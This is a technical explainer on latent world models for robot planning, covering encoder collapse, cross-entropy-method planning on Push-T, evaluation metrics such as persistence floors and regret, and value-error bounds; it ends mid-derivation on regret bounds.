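# Latent forward models in agents: does better prediction lead to better planning?

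## What a latent forward model is and how an agent plans with one

A latent forward model is a neural network that predicts how an agent's internal representation of its surroundings will change after an action. This representation, called the latent state, is a vector of numbers. It is sometimes called the hidden state or hidden representation. A second network, the encoder, computes it from what the agent observes, typically a camera image. Using both networks, an agent can predict the results of different courses of action and compare them before it moves. Researchers usually call the pair a world model. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term to machine learning in 1990, and David Ha and Schmidhuber revived it in 2018 with agents that learned to drive virtual cars inside their own simulations.

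A latent model predicts the vector that an encoder would compute from a future image, whereas some other world models predict the image pixel by pixel. The vector is far smaller than the image and can leave out detail irrelevant to the task. Developers train latent models, and often compare them, by the squared distance between the predicted vector and the one the encoder computes from what really happened. But agents use the models to choose actions, and a lower prediction error does not always lead to better choices.

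### The pushing task and its vocabulary

Push-T is a simulated robotics benchmark in which a small round pusher slides a T-shaped block across a flat surface. The agent controls the pusher and receives one image of the scene and another of the goal. In *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), both the pusher and the block must end up where the goal image shows them, and 25 moves are enough to get them there.

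The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from feedback. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In this task, it consists of the position of the pusher, the position and angle of the block, and how fast each is moving. The observation is what the agent receives, here an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A single image does not show motion, so the observation contains less information than the state. An action is a command, here two numbers that tell the pusher where to go. A reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, for instance 1 when the block is on its target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state or observation.

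The value of a state is the total future reward that an agent can expect from it under a given policy:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward after the $k$-th action from state $s$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A state can look close to the goal without having a high value. Suppose the block has to move a little to the left and the pusher is on its left side. The current image nearly matches the goal image, but the pusher must first travel around the block, which lowers the value.

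### Encoder, forward model and training loss

Write $o_t$ for the image at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action that follows it. The encoder $e$ and the forward model $f$ compute

$$z_t = e(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the latent state and the hat marks a prediction. Most systems feed $f$ the last few latent states and actions, because motion shows only across frames. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, point out that a network needs two frames to infer velocity and three to infer acceleration. On Push-T, Zhou and colleagues measured 76% success with one frame of history, 88% with two and 92% with three.

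Training requires a store of recorded trajectories, that is, images and the actions between them. For Push-T, Zhou and colleagues generated 18,500 trajectories by replaying expert demonstrations with various amounts of noise. The training procedure then adjusts the networks to make the following quantity small over all $N$ recorded transitions:

$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \left\| f(e(o_t), a_t) - e(o_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

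This is the L2 error, or mean squared error. The encoder produces the target $e(o_{t+1})$, so the loss compares two vectors and is not computed on the pixels of the next image.

To look further ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model: $\hat{z}_{t+2} = f(\hat{z}_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$, and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. The loss above starts every prediction from a true encoding, but in a rollout only the first prediction does. Each later one starts from the model's own output, so early errors carry forward. Some developers therefore add loss terms for predictions several steps ahead. Terver and colleagues found that a two-step term raised planning success in simulated environments and that longer ones lowered it again. On DROID, a collection of real robot-arm recordings, six steps worked best.

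A network can also reach a low training loss by drawing on future frames, which do not exist yet when the agent plans. Zhou and colleagues' network processes several frames at once, so a mask blocks it from reading frames later than the one it has to predict from. When they removed the mask, success with three frames of history fell from 92% to 8%.

### Why a learned target can collapse

The encoder produces both the forward model's input state and its target, so training can lower the error either by improving the forward model or by making the targets easier to predict. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder outputs the same vector $c$ for every image. A forward model that always outputs $c$ then has an error of $\|c - c\|^2 = 0$ on any data, but the latent state contains no information about the pusher or the block.

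*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares normal versions of one system, LeWorldModel, with versions trained without its anti-collapse term. Without the term, the prediction error five model steps ahead fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about two millionths. Closed-loop success, the share of episodes that the agent solves when it acts, observes the result and plans again, fell from 92% to 2% on Push-T. It also fell from 88% to 40% on Two-Room, a navigation task; from 55.6% to 18% on Reacher, a two-joint arm; and from 74% to 48% on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. Most of these figures come from 50 episodes of a single run, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the drop on Push-T is too large to be due to chance. When every image has nearly the same encoding, every outcome is nearly the same distance from the goal, so the agent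 has almost no basis for comparing plans.

A milder version of the same effect matters when comparing systems. If an encoder halves all its latent states and the forward model's predictions halve too, the squared L2 error falls to a quarter, but the agent's plans stay the same because every distance to the goal shrinks by the same factor.

Developers guard against collapse in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to freeze an encoder that has already been trained on a large set of images. This keeps the prediction targets fixed, but the latent state contains only what that encoder learned to represent. The choice of features also matters a great deal. Zhou and colleagues reached a 90% success rate on Push-T using the features that the image network DINOv2 computes for each small patch of an image, but only 44% using its single summary vector for the whole image.

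Another way to prevent collapse is to train a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the observation from the latent state, which is impossible if all latent states are the same. The Dreamer agents learn this way. However, reconstruction also encourages the encoder to keep visual detail that the task does not need. Adding a reconstruction loss lowered Push-T success from 92% to 80% in Zhou and colleagues' system and from 96% to 86% in LeWorldModel. Both systems already had another protection against collapse, so these results show how much adding reconstruction hurt performance but give little evidence of how well it works alone.

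A developer can also train the latent state to predict reward and value, as in MuZero and TD-MPC2. If the encoder collapses to a constant output, the model cannot predict rewards that differ between states, so the loss rises. This method needs training data with recorded rewards. When Zhou and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on data without rewards, it did not reach the goal in any test episode on four tasks.

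The last widely used remedy is a regularizer, an extra loss term that grows as latent states bunch together. It needs neither rewards nor a decoder, and the encoder can learn from the task's own images. But the extra terms are hard to balance against the prediction loss. PLDM, an earlier system that uses regularizers, has a seven-term loss with six adjustable weights.

### Two reward-free systems: DINO-WM and LeWorldModel

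DINO-WM and LeWorldModel are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 in which a network predicts the encoding of data rather than the data itself. Neither uses rewards. Each is given its task only at test time, as a goal image, so the same trained model can be used for many goals.

DINO-WM uses the frozen DINOv2 encoder, which divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and computes 384 numbers for each, about 75,000 in all. Only the forward model, a transformer with roughly 19 million parameters, learns from the robot data.

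LeWorldModel trains both networks together from raw pixels. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, compress each image into 192 numbers with an encoder of about 5 million parameters and predict the next latent state with a transformer of about 10 million. Training takes a few hours on one graphics processor. The loss has two terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \cdot \text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

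$Z$ is a batch of latent states, and SIGReg measures how far their distribution is from a standard Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions, tests how close the values along each direction are to a bell curve, and averages the results. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies this approach because it implies that a distribution is Gaussian if all its one-dimensional projections are. A collapsed encoder maps every input to the same point, so its projections are far from a bell curve and the penalty is large. The weight $\lambda$ is the only setting that needs careful tuning. Success on Push-T stayed above 80% for values from 0.01 to 0.2 but dropped sharply at 0.5, where the regularizer outweighed the prediction term.

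| | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | DINOv2, frozen | trained together with the forward model |
| Latent state | 196 patches of 384 numbers | 192 numbers |
| Protection against collapse | the encoder cannot change | SIGReg |
| Push-T success, as Maes and colleagues measured it | 92% | 96% |

PLDM reached 78% in the same test. LeWorldModel also did better than DINO-WM on Reacher and slightly worse on Cube. On Two-Room, the simplest of the four tasks, it did worse than both other models. Maes and colleagues suspect that an environment with so few degrees of freedom fits poorly into a 192-dimensional Gaussian distribution. They also found that a small network could read the agent's position from LeWorldModel's latent states as well as from PLDM's, so missing information about position does not explain the gap.

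Success rates from different test beds are hard to compare. Terver and colleagues measured 66% for DINO-WM on Push-T, where Zhou and colleagues had reported 90%. Terver and colleagues averaged over several late stages of training and ran 96 episodes at each, while Zhou and colleagues used 50 start-and-goal pairs. These choices may explain part of the difference. LeWorldModel's results have been reproduced more closely so far, with Min and colleagues measuring 89% over 256 episodes.

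### Planning by the cross-entropy method

Both systems choose actions with a planner rather than a policy. Each time, the planner uses the forward model to compare possible actions and pick among them. Both systems plan with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which searches by repeated sampling. One model step covers five moves of the pusher, and a plan is five model steps long, so it contains 25 moves, or 50 numbers. With Maes and colleagues' settings for Push-T, the procedure runs as follows.

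1. Encode the current image as $z_0$ and the goal image as $z_g$.
2. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each sequence is a candidate.
3. For each candidate, roll the forward model out for five steps, which gives a predicted final latent state $\hat{z}_5$.
4. Compute the candidate's cost, the goal distance $C = \|\hat{z}_5 - z_g\|^2$.
5. Keep the 30 candidates with the lowest cost, and set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the 30.
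6. Draw 300 new candidates from the updated distribution and repeat, for 30 rounds in total.
7. Execute the mean of the final distribution, take a new image and start again from step 1.

To make one plan, the agent scores up to 9,000 candidate action sequences, using up to 45,000 one-step predictions. LeWorldModel does this in under a second, about 48 times faster than DINO-WM, largely because its latent state is much smaller. Each episode allows 50 moves, so the agent plans at most twice.

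Replanning from a new image limits the effect of prediction errors, because the new rollout starts from the encoding of a real observation. Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM with and without replanning. When it executed a single plan without new observations, it solved 86% of Push-T episodes, 80% of maze episodes and 74% of episodes in a task with a wall and a door. Replanning raised these figures to 90%, 98% and 96%.

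CEM uses the goal distances only to rank the candidates, so doubling every distance, or adding the same amount to each, would not change which 30 it keeps. The distances only need to be smaller for candidates that would really end near the goal than for the others.

The choice of planner has a large effect on planning success. Because the forward model is differentiable, a program can also start from one plan and adjust its actions step by step in the direction that reduces the goal distance. Maes and colleagues compared several planners of this kind with CEM on LeWorldModel, keeping the model and its prediction error the same. Plain gradient descent solved 26% of Push-T episodes and Adam, a more refined variant, solved 84%, against 96% for CEM. Terver and colleagues compared planners across eight tasks and found CEM with the squared distance best overall, although gradient methods did well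 on some robot-arm tasks where the agent can reach the goal by always moving closer to it.

Forward models have two other main uses. In imagined rollouts, the agent trains a policy or a value estimate on predicted rather than real experience, as the Dreamer agents do. In tree search, the agent builds a branching tree of possible futures and focuses its search on the promising branches, as MuZero does.

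### The question in exact form

A forward model is trained to match recorded futures one at a time, but a planner uses it to compare many futures that start from the same situation, most of which never happened. A model with lower prediction error can therefore lead to worse plans, as a small invented example shows. Suppose the latent state is a single number, the block's position along a line, and the target is at 10. Candidate 1 would really bring the block to 7 and candidate 2 would bring it to 8, so candidate 2 is better. Model A predicts 7.8 and 7.4, and model B predicts 5 and 6. The mean squared error is 0.5 for A and 4 for B. Yet a planner with model A picks candidate 1, while a planner with model B picks candidate 2, because B's predictions are both too low by 2 and so stay in the right order.

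The example shows only that a reversal is possible. Terver and colleagues warn that even models that predict long action sequences faithfully do not automatically succeed at planning. It still seems natural to expect that reducing error helps, because a model with no error on any candidate would give the same ranking as the encodings of the candidates' real outcomes.

A fair test compares two forward models, $f_A$ and $f_B$, with the same encoder, planner and tasks. The encoder must be the same because a shrunken or collapsed latent space lowers the error without improving prediction, and the planner must be the same because the choice of planner alone can move success from 26% to 96%. If $L(f_A) < L(f_B)$ on data that neither model has trained on, the question is whether the agent that plans with $f_A$ chooses better actions than the agent that plans with $f_B$. Better actions can mean higher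 closed-loop success or lower regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available.

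## How predictions in a hidden representation are scored

Comparing two forward models requires one score for how well each predicts and another for how well the agent acts with it. Researchers can choose from many scores, and their choice can affect which model looks better. The easiest scores to compute need only the model and some recorded data, while the hardest need a simulator or a robot to carry out the chosen actions.

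### Error one step and several steps ahead

One-step error is the training loss $L$ on recordings that the model has not trained on. It gives no information about how errors build up over a rollout. Rollout error does. It compares the last prediction of a rollout on recorded actions with the encoding of what really happened $H$ steps after the start:

$$L_H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left\| \hat{z}_{t+H} - e(o_{t+H}) \right\|^2$$

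On Push-T, $H = 5$ covers a whole plan.

Both scores use only recorded actions, but a planner mostly tries others. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that low error on held-out data is therefore the wrong objective for control. Recent motion in a recording also often reveals the next action. A pusher that has been moving left will probably keep moving left, so a forward model can predict fairly well while making little use of the action it receives.

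Min and colleagues tested whether models use the action by replacing each action with the average action in the data. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's one-step error rose to about 31 times its normal value, while that of the agent DreamerV3 rose to only 1.2 times. Both models therefore use the action, but the results don't show that LeWorldModel uses it better, because each model's error is in the units of its own latent space.

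### Why raw errors from different encoders do not compare

Halving every latent state cuts the error to a quarter without changing any plan. More generally, multiplying every latent state by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies the error by $\alpha^2$:

$$\left\| \alpha\hat{z} - \alpha z \right\|^2 = \alpha^2 \left\| \hat{z} - z \right\|^2$$

Distances to the goal change by the same factor, so a developer could make the reported error as low as desired without changing the agent's behavior.

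Raw error can also fall while the agent gets worse, as it did when Min and colleagues removed LeWorldModel's regularizer.

The size of the latent state also affects the score. A squared distance sums over coordinates, and DINO-WM's latent state has almost 400 times as many as LeWorldModel's. Averaging over coordinates removes this effect but favors latent states that mostly represent motionless background, which is easy to predict.

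The usual remedy is to divide the error by the natural spread of the encodings. This gives the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{A}{S}$$

$A$ is the model's mean squared error, and $S$ is the error from always predicting the average encoding. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Rescaling the latent space multiplies $A$ and $S$ by the same factor, so it doesn't change the score.

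But the score still depends on which average the tester measures the spread around. DINO-WM's latent state is a grid of patches by channels, so the tester can use each channel's average or each patch's average. In *Persistence Floors*, Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026) computed $R^2$ both ways for a DINO-WM forward model with random, untrained weights on a maze task. The same predictions scored −0.57 with the channel averages and +0.54 with the patch averages.

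### The "nothing changes" baseline

Consecutive images in these tasks look almost the same, so a forward model that simply copies the current latent state can score well. Forecasters call this copying rule persistence. If $B$ is its mean squared error, its own score is $1 - B/S$, which Surazhsky and colleagues call the persistence floor. They then measure how far a model gets from the floor toward a perfect score:

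$$\text{lift} = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}} = 1 - \frac{A}{B}$$

A lift of 0 means the model is as good as copying, and a negative lift means it is worse. The spread $S$ cancels out, so the lift does not depend on the grouping. The untrained model that scored −0.57 or +0.54 has a lift of −28.39 either way, so its squared error is about 29 times that of copying.

The floor set by copying is often high. If the encodings have stable statistics over time and a correlation of $\rho$ from one step to the next, the floor equals $2\rho - 1$, so a correlation of 0.95 gives 0.90. Surazhsky and colleagues measured the floor for four released models and found it above 0.5 in 28 of 38 combinations of model, environment and grouping. In their own navigation model, copying explained 99.62% of the variance, more than the forward model's 97.94%.

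DINO-WM and LeWorldModel pass this test, with one-step lifts of 0.81 and 0.96 on Push-T, but some of the baselines that Zhou and colleagues compared with DINO-WM do not. Their table ranks five methods by how closely the predicted images match the next frame of Push-T. Copying the previous frame would have ranked second, though its lead over one of the four methods below it could be noise. Even so, 11 of 14 recent papers that reported some measure of prediction quality gave no baseline of this kind.

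The comparison is easy to add. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) describes a version for video models that replaces the forward model with the identity function and keeps the encoder and scoring rule, so any difference in score comes from the forward model. But an encoder can still inflate lift by including something that changes quickly and is trivial to predict, such as a step counter.

### Latent rollout consistency

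Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, apply $R^2$ to long rollouts. They start one rollout at the beginning of each test episode, feed in the recorded actions and compare the prediction after $H$ steps with the encoding of the real observations. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) is the variance-weighted $R^2$ between the two. It computes a separate $R^2$ for each coordinate across episodes and averages them with weights proportional to each coordinate's variance. The weights cancel the individual denominators, which leaves

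$$\text{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left\| \hat{z}_{i,H} - z_{i,H} \right\|^2}{\sum_i \left\| z_{i,H} - \bar{z}_H \right\|^2}$$

where $i$ runs over the episodes and $\bar{z}_H$ is the average encoding at step $H$. Coordinates that hardly vary count for little.

To check LRC, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider translated the predicted latent states into physical quantities such as angles and speeds, and scored those against the simulator. Across models and environments, LRC had a rank correlation of 0.81 with this physical score, compared with 0.71 for raw L2 distance. L2 is therefore less reliable when encoders differ, but still useful.

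A high LRC does not rule out collapse, since a nearly constant latent state can be easy to predict. An agent can also succeed despite a low LRC. In a test on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the true simulator and corrupted only the encoder. LRC fell sharply, but the reward could stay high. They also found trained agents with high reward and low LRC.

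### Reading physical quantities from the latent state

A probe is a small network trained to estimate a physical quantity from a frozen model's latent state. Its error is in millimetres or degrees, so researchers can compare it across encoders.

A probe can test the encoder and the forward model separately. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) describes a protocol that trains the decoder $D$ only on encodings of real images, freezes it and applies it to both encodings and predictions:

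$$E_{\text{repr}} = d\big(D(e(o_{t+1})),\, s_{t+1}\big), \qquad E_{\text{pred}} = d\big(D(\hat{z}_{t+1}),\, s_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the true physical state and $d$ is a normalized squared error. The difference $E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}}$ is the error the forward model adds. If it is close to zero, nearly all the error comes from the encoder or the probe, and the test gives little information about prediction.

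Probes need baselines as well. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports the error in an object's position for robot-arm tasks, counting only steps in which the object moved more than 5 millimetres. It compares the models with rules that assume no motion, constant velocity or the average position.

Probes can recover the state accurately from real encodings even when the model's predictions are bad. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the simulator's transitions without changing the encoding, the probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the reward fell. If probes are applied to predicted latent states instead, long rollouts can drift away from the encodings the probes were trained on, and the probes may then decode the state incorrectly.

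Information that a probe can read may also have little influence on the plan. The goal distance sums over all coordinates, so a quantity that accounts for a small part of the latent state hardly changes it. This may be one reason LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM on Two-Room even though a probe could read the agent's position equally well from both.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, use a probe to recover the action that led from one latent state to the next. If the probe fails, different actions have nearly the same effect on the latent state, so the planner has little basis for choosing between them. On Cube, the rank correlation between the probe's score and planning success was 0.81, compared with 0.50 for prediction loss. The probe takes 3 to 5 seconds per model once the latent states are stored, while measuring success in the simulator takes minutes to hours.

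### Ranking candidates and regret

Testing whether a model orders candidates correctly requires the outcomes of actions that nobody recorded, which a simulator can supply. Min and colleagues ran 300 candidates in a simulator, resetting it to exactly the same state before each one. They scored each real outcome by its physical distance from the goal. On Push-T, that distance is the larger of the block's position error divided by 20 units and its angle error divided by 20 degrees.

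The rank correlation between the model's ordering of $n$ candidates and the real one is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between candidate $j$'s two ranks, assuming no ties. Min and colleagues compute it once with predicted outcomes and once with the encodings of the real outcomes. If the encodings of real outcomes also give a poor ordering, a better forward model cannot be expected to fix it, because the fault is in the encoder or the goal distance. Their results, which differ greatly between tasks, come from experiments that hold the candidates fixed.

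Rank correlation gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top, but CEM only needs to find the best 30 of its 300 candidates. Regret scores only the model's pick, as the return of the best candidate minus the return of the one the model picked.

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark whose leaderboard opened in July 2026, uses regret as its main score. Each question gives the model eight frames of history and five action sequences: four similar ones and one random one. Reka has already run all five in the real environment, which here is usually a game or a simulated robot. The model predicts the reward of each sequence, and a fixed rule picks the highest total. The score is

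$$\text{normalized regret} = \frac{\text{best return} - \text{return of the pick}}{\text{best return} - \text{return of the random sequence}}$$

so 0 is the best choice and 1 is no better than random. In one question a robot arm has to press a button, and the five real returns are 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33.

Rank correlation and regret can diverge widely on these five sequences. A model that orders them correctly except for swapping the top two has a rank correlation of 0.9, but it picks the sequence worth 272 and has a normalized regret of 0.59. A model that puts the best sequence first and reverses the order of the other four has a rank correlation of 0 and a regret of 0.

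A model can pick the right sequence by luck, so Reka also reports the error in predicted reward. The benchmark has more than 100 tracks, including Atari games and robot-arm tasks. It works with any model that predicts rewards, so DINO-WM and LeWorldModel would need an added reward predictor. It does not test replanning, and choosing among five sequences is much easier than searching through 9,000 candidates.

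A wider search is more likely to find a candidate that the model overrates. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, propose measuring this with an exploitability gap, which is the return the model predicts for the policy optimized inside it minus the policy's actual return. A large positive gap means the optimizer has found behavior that works only in the model.

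### Eight levels of evidence

Yu and colleagues surveyed how researchers test world models for robots and similar agents, and arranged the tests by how directly they bear on decisions.

| Level | Question | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Visual plausibility | Does the output look real? | Whether the action had any effect |
| L1 Logged-future prediction | Does the prediction match held-out recordings? | What other actions would have done |
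| L2 Semantic alignment | Does the outcome fit the instruction and the scene? | Whether contacts and forces are right |
| L3 Physical plausibility | Does the outcome obey physics and geometry? | Whether it follows from the agent's own action |
| L4 Action controllability | Does a different action change the outcome correctly? | Whether the model can tell which outcome is better |
| L5 Reward and value fidelity | Are predicted reward, success and value accurate? | Whether the remaining errors change the choice |
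| L6 Policy ranking | Does the model rank policies as reality does? | What happens where no tested policy has been |
| L7 Planning utility | Does using the model improve decisions? | Which part of the system deserves the credit |

One-step and rollout error belong to L1, even when the errors are in latent space, and so does LRC. Closed-loop success belongs to L7. A model can do poorly at L1 and well at L7, so it doesn't have to pass the levels in order. Yu and colleagues complain that many papers draw conclusions about decisions from lower-level evidence. They recommend never letting a good score at a low level make up for a bad one at a higher level.

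### Closed-loop success and the planner's share

Closed-loop success is closest to what a developer wants, but it measures the combined performance of the encoder, forward model, goal distance and planner. It is also noisy. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will usually score between 82% and 98% in a test of 50 episodes, a range wide enough to hide most differences between good models.

Using the same planner with two forward models does not fully separate the models' effects from the planner's. Both models may score the same candidate action sequences in the first round of CEM, but CEM keeps different ones for each model, so after a few rounds the models are scoring different sequences. One model may lead the search toward actions that its training data cover well, and the other toward actions where its predictions are unreliable.

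In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) observed a search of this kind fail. The planner they tested executed the single candidate plan with the lowest predicted cost and repeated one action throughout each model step. On 24 Push-T tasks, 35% of the planned five-move displacements fell outside the range of the training data. The chosen plans had a median predicted cost of 0.132, but the states the agent reached had a median cost of 0.535.

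Yin and colleagues also estimated how many failures come from the planner. They define model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach with the same model, cost and computing budget, and call the rest search error:

$$F(M, P_0) = E_{\text{model}}(M) + E_{\text{search}}(M, P_0)$$

$F(M, P_0)$ is the failure rate of model $M$ with its usual planner $P_0$. Nobody can try every planner, but a better planner within the same limits gives a lower bound on the search error.

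Yin and colleagues reduced planning failures by changing how CEM samples moves. DINO-WM's forward model reads moves in blocks of five, and the moves in its training data change little within a block. The usual planner draws all five independently, so they partly cancel out and the pusher rarely travels as far as it does in the data. They instead drew one move per block and repeated it five times. Across three models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. The search therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures, or 38% at the lower end of the uncertainty.

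Changing the planner can affect results more than changing the forward model being tested. DDP-WM, a later system, uses DINO-WM's encoder and training data with a different forward model. On Wall, a navigation task, DINO-WM failed in 13 of 150 episodes. Switching to DDP-WM's forward model removed 2 of those failures, while keeping DINO-WM's forward model and changing the planner's sampling removed 11.

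## What mathematics says about prediction error and decision quality

Theorists have proved, in several forms, that an agent's plans are close to the best possible if its forward model is accurate enough in every situation the agent might reach. These guarantees depend on the largest error anywhere, or on the average error over the states the agent will visit, but developers measure the average error over recorded data.

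### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh proved the best-known guarantee, the simulation lemma, in work on how agents should explore. It compares the real environment with a model that has the same states and actions but slightly wrong rewards and next-state probabilities. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in any state's expected reward, and $\epsilon_T$ the largest error in its next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the value $\hat V(s)$ of any policy in the model then satisfies

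$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

As the model's errors shrink to zero, so does the error in value, but the constants are large. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, the highest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, and the factor in front of $\epsilon_T$ is 4,950. If the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02, because the sum counts that 1% both where it is missing and where it was added. The lemma then allows a value error of 99 out of 100, which is almost no guarantee.

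Part of this looseness comes from the proof. It adds a fresh 1% of misplaced probability at every step, and over a long horizon the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions, which keeps at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon_T/2$ of its size at each step and never becomes negative. This gives

$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le V_{\max} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma'}$$

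Here $V_{\max} = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the maximum value, and $\gamma' = (1-\epsilon_T/2)\,\gamma$ acts as a slightly lower discount factor. For the same 1% error, the limit falls from 99 to 49.75. A simple environment reaches this limit, so no smaller one is possible. The agent stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step, but the model gives it a 1% chance per step of moving to a state with no reward. The value is 50.25 under the model, but the true value is 100. With a tenth of the error, the limit is 9.0.

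An agent that plans with a model follows the policy with the highest predicted value. If the model's prediction of each policy's value is off by at most ε, the chosen policy's true value is at most 2ε below the best policy's, because the model can overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one, each by up to ε.

### The latent version

The simulation lemma treats a predicted state as wrong even if it is almost identical to the real one. A latent forward model hardly ever predicts the next vector exactly, so nearly all its predictions would count as completely wrong. *DeepMDP* (Gelada et al., 2019) solves this problem by measuring the distance between the predicted state and the real one.

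Their model consists of an encoder, a forward model and a network that predicts reward from the latent state. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance, over all states and actions, between the predicted latent state and the encoding of what really happens. (For random environments they use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It reduces to the ordinary distance when nothing is random.) Let $\delta_R$ be the largest error in predicted reward. The guarantee also needs the value to be smooth, meaning that it changes by at most $K_V$ per unit of latent distance. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, and $\bar Q$ is the same quantity computed in the latent model, then

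$$|Q(s,a) - \bar Q(e(s),a)| \le \frac{\delta_R + \gamma K_V \delta}{1-\gamma}$$

For the best policy in the latent model, $K_V$ is at most $K_R/(1-\gamma K)$. $K_R$ is the most the predicted reward can change per unit of latent distance, and $K$ is the stretch factor, the most that one step of the forward model can multiply the distance between two latent states. This bound holds only if $K$ is below $1/\gamma$, which is about 1.01 for a discount of 0.99. Gelada and colleagues call this assumption relatively strong, and note that it is unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time.

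The bound depends heavily on $K$. With $K_R = 1$, a perfect reward network and $\delta = 0.01$, the value error is at most 9.1 if the model shrinks differences between latent states by a tenth per step ($K = 0.9$), and at most 99 if it leaves them unchanged ($K = 1$). When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error of 99 is about the whole range of possible values. Contact and timing can also make the value change abruptly. Gelada and colleagues give the example of the video game Pong without randomness, where the value would be a step function of the paddle's position because a tiny shift decides whether the paddle reaches the ball.

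They also proved that if $\delta$ and $\delta_R$ are average errors over the states and actions a policy visits, the same formula bounds the average value error for that policy. The average distance is at most the square root of the L2 error, so a low L2 error gives a guarantee when the test data come from that policy. But a planner's choices depend on its model, so data recorded before the model exists usually come from another policy.

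The reward error $\delta_R$ also matters, because a collapsed encoder has $\delta = 0$ and the collapse shows up only as a large $\delta_R$. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel do not predict rewards, so the theorem does not cover them as they stand.

### How one-step errors compound

Suppose the forward model's one-step error is at most $\delta$ from any true latent state, and its stretch factor is $K$. Let $E_k$ be the distance between predicted and true latent states after $k$ steps of a rollout. The next prediction is wrong for two reasons. It starts from a slightly wrong place, which contributes at most $K E_k$, and the model makes a new error of at most $\delta$:

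$$E_{k+1} \le K E_k + \delta$$

Starting from $E_0 = 0$ and applying this $H$ times gives

$$E_H \le \delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{H-1})$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and 25 steps, the error is at most 0.25 if the model does not stretch differences ($K = 1$), and at most about 0.98 if it stretches them by a factor of 1.1 per step. If $K = 0.9$, the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout is.

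These are worst cases, in which every new error points in the same direction as the old ones. With $K = 1$, independent errors in random directions would typically add up to about 0.05 after 25 steps, because they partly cancel.

A single stretch factor can also hide temporary growth in error. For a forward model that multiplies the latent state by a matrix, *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* replaces the powers of $K$ with the sizes of the matrix's powers. For example, the matrix with rows $(0.9, 1)$ and $(0, 0.9)$ has both eigenvalues equal to 0.9, so every error eventually shrinks to zero. But an initial error of 1 in the second coordinate causes an error of almost 3.9 in the first coordinate after nine or ten steps. A planner that looks ten steps ahead would compare its candidates when this error is largest.

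### Regret is at most twice the largest cost gap

The results so far concern values and latent states, but a planner such as the cross-entropy method needs only the cost of each candidate. Let $\hat D(u)$ be the distance from the latent state predicted for candidate $u$ to the encoding of the goal, and let $D(u)$ be the distance from the encoding of the actual outcome of $u$ to the encoding of the goal. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel use the squared distance, but squaring does not change which candidate has the lowest cost.

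Let $\hat u$ be the candidate with the lowest predicted cost and $u^*$ the one with the lowest true cost, and let $g$ be the largest gap $|\hat D(u) - D(u)|$ over all candidates. Then

$$D(\hat u) \;\le\; \hat D(\hat u) + g \;\le\; \hat D(u^*) + g \;\le\; D(u^*) + 2g$$

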